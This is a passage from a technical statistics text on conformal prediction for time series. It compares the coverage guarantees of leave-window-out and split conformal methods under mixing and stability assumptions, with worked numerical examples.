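In the moving-average simulation with 200 training pairs, two nearest neighbours and τ = 5, the block length is 6 and ν = 2 × 6/200 = 0.06. The coverage loss is 2√0.06 + 6/200 = 0.52, so the theorem for exact embeddings guarantees only 38 per cent coverage for a 90 per cent target. Jiang and colleagues observed coverage close to 90 per cent. With τ = 2, the shortest window that allows an exact embedding, the guarantee rises to 54 per cent. At τ = 5, reducing the coverage loss to 0.05 would take about 19,400 training pairs.

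When the dimension is high, most of the slack comes from using too large a value of ν. The two nearest neighbours of the new input are then the pair just before it and some unrelated pair. A random block contains the unrelated pair with probability 0.03 and the latest pair with probability 0.005, so the true ν is about 0.035. Using this value raises the guarantee to about 50 per cent.

Most of the rest comes from Markov's inequality in the quantile lemma, which allows for samples in which many scores change at once. On average, 7 of the 200 scores change. If 7 changed in every sample, the quantile would move by at most 7 ranks, and coverage would be at least 83.5 per cent. This bound is still pessimistic, because it assumes that every change lowers a residual and that the six scores we cannot compute are all unfavourable. A change only replaces one unrelated neighbour with another, which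 does not reduce the error on average.

The version for series that are only mixing is far weaker. In the same simulation its loss exceeds 1 for every τ ≥ 2, so it gives no guarantee. Even if ν and β(τ + 1) are both zero, a loss below 0.05 requires (2τ + 2)/n to be below 0.0001, which means more than four million points when τ = 200. If β(k) = k⁻², the best window is about 244, and reaching a loss of 0.05 takes about 7.3 million points. The weather model needs about 1.1 million points for the same loss, although the direct embedding gives a loss of less than 0.01 with 10,000.

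These figures reflect the analysis of quantiles more than the leaving out of windows. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026), in *Next-token functional estimation*, also leave out windows, but to estimate averages, such as a classifier's expected error at the next point. They also assume mixing and out-of-sample stability to deletions, together with a limit on the influence of single points. Their estimator of the probability that a Markov chain's next state has not occurred before has a mean squared error of order T/n, where T is the chain's mixing time. They prove that no estimator can improve on this order for all such chains. In their simulation of a chain with a mixing time of 4, the error of the leave-one-out estimator did not shrink as n grew.

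### When the series changes or never forgets

Every point of a cyclically exchangeable sequence has the same distribution. So if the distributions of the first and last points of a series are a total variation distance d apart, ρ_τ is at least d/2. If a price series rises steadily until its early and late prices no longer overlap, ρ_τ is at least 1/2 and the guarantee is vacuous. Forecasting price changes instead of prices may help.

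A milder violation occurs in engineering and robotics. Lee and Matni (2024) point out in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* that even a stable linear system with Gaussian noise is usually not stationary, because it does not start in its long-run distribution. If a series starts at zero and each later value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, its variance reaches 88 per cent of its long-run value after 10 steps and 98.5 per cent after 20. Discarding the first few dozen points therefore removes most of the problem.

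Lee and Matni also prove a guarantee for such systems directly. Their predictor is fixed in advance, and a single trajectory of T points serves only to set the width of the prediction sets. With probability at least 1 − δ over trajectories, the miss rate in the long-run distribution exceeds its target by at most

√(ln(a/(δ − Tβ(a)))/m), where T = am.

Here β(a) measures how far the distribution a steps ahead is from the long-run distribution. The proof treats points a steps apart as independent, which leaves only m points. For 10,000 days of the weather model with a = 60 and δ = 0.05, the excess is about 0.21. This guarantee applies to the observed trajectory, so it is stronger than a guarantee of average coverage.

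Mixing can fail even in very simple series. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) discusses the recursion W_t = W_{t−1}/2 + B_t, where each B_t is a coin toss, 0 or 1. The binary digits of W_t record all the tosses up to time t, so a value a thousand steps later still determines today's value exactly. The mixing coefficients and the switch coefficients therefore equal 1 at every lag. Jiang and colleagues show that Ψ_τ ≤ 2ρ_τ, so the embedding coefficient ρ_τ is at least about 1/2, and the LWO bounds are also vacuous.

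Old tosses have little effect in practice, because changing one changes the value j steps later by only 2⁻ʲ. Zhai and colleagues simulated a regression with noise derived from this series. Split conformal intervals built around estimated quantiles had coverage within one percentage point of the 90 per cent target, for training and calibration sets of 128 to 4,096 points each.

Their own theory measures dependence by the effect of replacing one past noise term. It covers this series and some series with long memory, whose autocorrelations fade too slowly to have a finite sum. But it requires the fitted quantiles to converge to the true ones as the sample grows, whereas the stability-based guarantees hold even for a predictor that is permanently wrong.

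### Symmetric and stable training

The rotation argument works only if the algorithm ignores the order of its training pairs, because rotation changes that order. Without this symmetry, training on the rotated data could produce a different predictor even though the points are the same.

A useful coverage guarantee requires a very small ν. At ν = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage falls by 2√0.05, or 45 percentage points. Keeping this loss to 5 points requires that the score change by more than t in at most one case in 1,600. For bagging with n = 10,000, blocks of six points, and bags that include each point with probability 0.01, the earlier bound gave t = 0.014 at ν = 0.05. At ν = 1/1,600, t is 0.12, so the interval grows by 12 per cent of the range of the predictions on each side.

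Since black-box tests can rarely certify stability, the theorem is in practice most useful for algorithms whose stability has a proof.

### Choosing the window

A longer window weakens the dependence between the stand-in and the remaining data, but the algorithm must then remain stable when a longer block is removed. *Conditional Independence Testing in Time Series* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a different setting. The paper assumes that the regressions behind its test change little when a block of consecutive points is removed.

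The best window for the bound therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the series. In the weather model with 10,000 points, it is about 65 for an algorithm with ν = 0. For five nearest neighbours, ν = 5(τ + 1)/n, and the best window is about 23, which guarantees 66 per cent coverage. In practice, a window somewhat longer than the bound's optimum may be sensible, because the bound overstates how much instability reduces coverage.

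All these theorems assume that the analyst fixes τ before seeing the data. An analyst who tries several windows and reports the narrowest interval may select a window whose residuals are small by chance, which can reduce coverage.

An analyst who computes LWO intervals for τ = 5, 20 and 50 can safely report the widest one, after any widening has been included. All LWO intervals are centred on the full-data prediction, so the widest contains the others and has at least the coverage of the best of the three, whichever that is. This requires three times as many training runs, and the interval may be wider than necessary.

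### Why split conformal prediction is robust

Unmodified split conformal prediction performs well on many time series. Barber and Pananjady explain why without assuming stability or symmetric training.

Suppose first that the predictor is fixed in advance, so that each of the n calibration points and the new point has a score that no deletion can change. Delete τ of these n + 1 scores. The quantile moves by at most τ/(n + 1) in rank. Now exchange the two remaining parts, so that the k-th score takes the last place, which the new point's score occupied. This changes the probability of coverage by at most the switch coefficient for that position. Averaged over all k, the probability that a score lies below the quantile of the whole set is at least its nominal value, simply by the definition of a quantile. The coverage is therefore at least

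1 − α − τ/(n + 1) − Ψ_τ, for every τ.

There is no square root because the calibration scores all come from one predictor and the proof does not need to compare scores from different training sets.

In the experiment that motivated the theory, Barber and Pananjady used the true regression function as the predictor and a moving average of order t as the noise. The loss of coverage appeared to grow in proportion to t/n. The bound explains this, since a gap of t points removes all dependence and leaves a loss of at most t/(n + 1). Oliveira and colleagues had earlier given a loss of order √(t/n). With t = 10 and n = 1,000, t/(n + 1) is about 0.01 and √(t/n) is 0.1.

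If the predictor comes from the first part of the series, the earliest calibration points may depend on it. The proof discards τ* of them from the analysis, though not from the method. With m calibration points and no memory, the loss for a stationary series is then at most

(τ + ατ*)/(m − τ* + 1) + 2β(τ + 1) + 2β(τ* + 1).

For the moving average with 100 calibration pairs and τ = τ* = 2, this is 0.022, so the guaranteed coverage is 87.8 per cent. LWO's theorem with τ = 5 guarantees 38 per cent on the same data, although both methods had coverage close to 90 per cent in the simulation.

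The coverage guarantee is weaker for a predictor with memory, because using L lags adds L to the numerator and subtracts it from the denominator. With 24 lags and 150 calibration points, this lowers the guaranteed coverage by 24/127, or about 19 percentage points, before any allowance for dependence.

The rate cannot improve much in general. For any b between 0 and 1, Barber and Pananjady construct a stationary series for which the smallest value of τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ + 1) is at most b, yet a fixed predictor loses about (1 − α)b/4 of its coverage. With probability b/4, the scores rise steadily until the end, so the new point has the largest score and the interval misses it; otherwise the points are independent. Barber and Pananjady also show that, when no two scores are equal, coverage cannot exceed its target by much more than the same loss terms, so weak dependence does not make the intervals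 needlessly wide.

On the evidence so far, LWO gives narrower intervals than split conformal prediction but a weaker coverage guarantee. Its advantage in width is greatest when data are scarce, which is also when its theorem is weakest. When data are plentiful, split conformal prediction loses less by using half of them for training, so there is little reason to prefer LWO, which requires stronger assumptions.

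### Leaving out windows without stability

For exchangeable data, the jackknife+ avoids the stability assumption by using the leave-one-out predictions at the new input instead of centring the interval on a single prediction. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether a similar change could work for LWO. The tournament argument behind the jackknife+ also applies to a series that fits on a circle.

Let f₋ₖ be the predictor trained without point k and the τ points after it, and let sₖ be its absolute residual at k. The jackknife+ formula then gives the prediction interval, with these predictors and residuals in place of the leave-one-out ones.

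For each pair of points on the circle, we delete both points and the τ points after each, train on the rest, and compare the predictor's errors on the pair. When the pair is the new point and a point k, the τ points after the new point are imaginary, so the predictor is exactly f₋ₖ, which we have already computed. If the interval does not contain the new response, the new point has the larger error in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons.

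Let m be the number of points with that many wins. Each has at most n + τ + 1 − m opponents outside this group, and the average number of wins inside it is at most (m − 1)/2. It follows that

m ≤ 2α(n + 1) + 2τ − 1.

By rotation, the new point is no more likely than any other to belong to the group. The interval therefore misses with probability below 2α + 2τ/(n + τ + 1). If the embedding is only approximate, the probability of a miss rises by at most ρ_τ, so the coverage is at least

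1 − 2α − 2τ/(n + τ + 1) − ρ_τ.

The algorithm's output must still not depend on the order of the training pairs, but the algorithm need not be stable. For the moving average with n = 200 and τ = 5, the guarantee is 75 per cent at α = 0.1 and 85 per cent at α = 0.05 for any such algorithm. For five nearest neighbours in the weather model with 10,000 points, it is about 89 per cent at α = 0.05. As with the original jackknife+, a guarantee near 90 per cent requires a nominal target of 95 per cent, which makes the intervals wider.

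The tournament argument does not settle the case of series that are only mixing. The proof for that case masks part of the data and relies on stability to justify restoring it, and the tournament argument does not replace that step.
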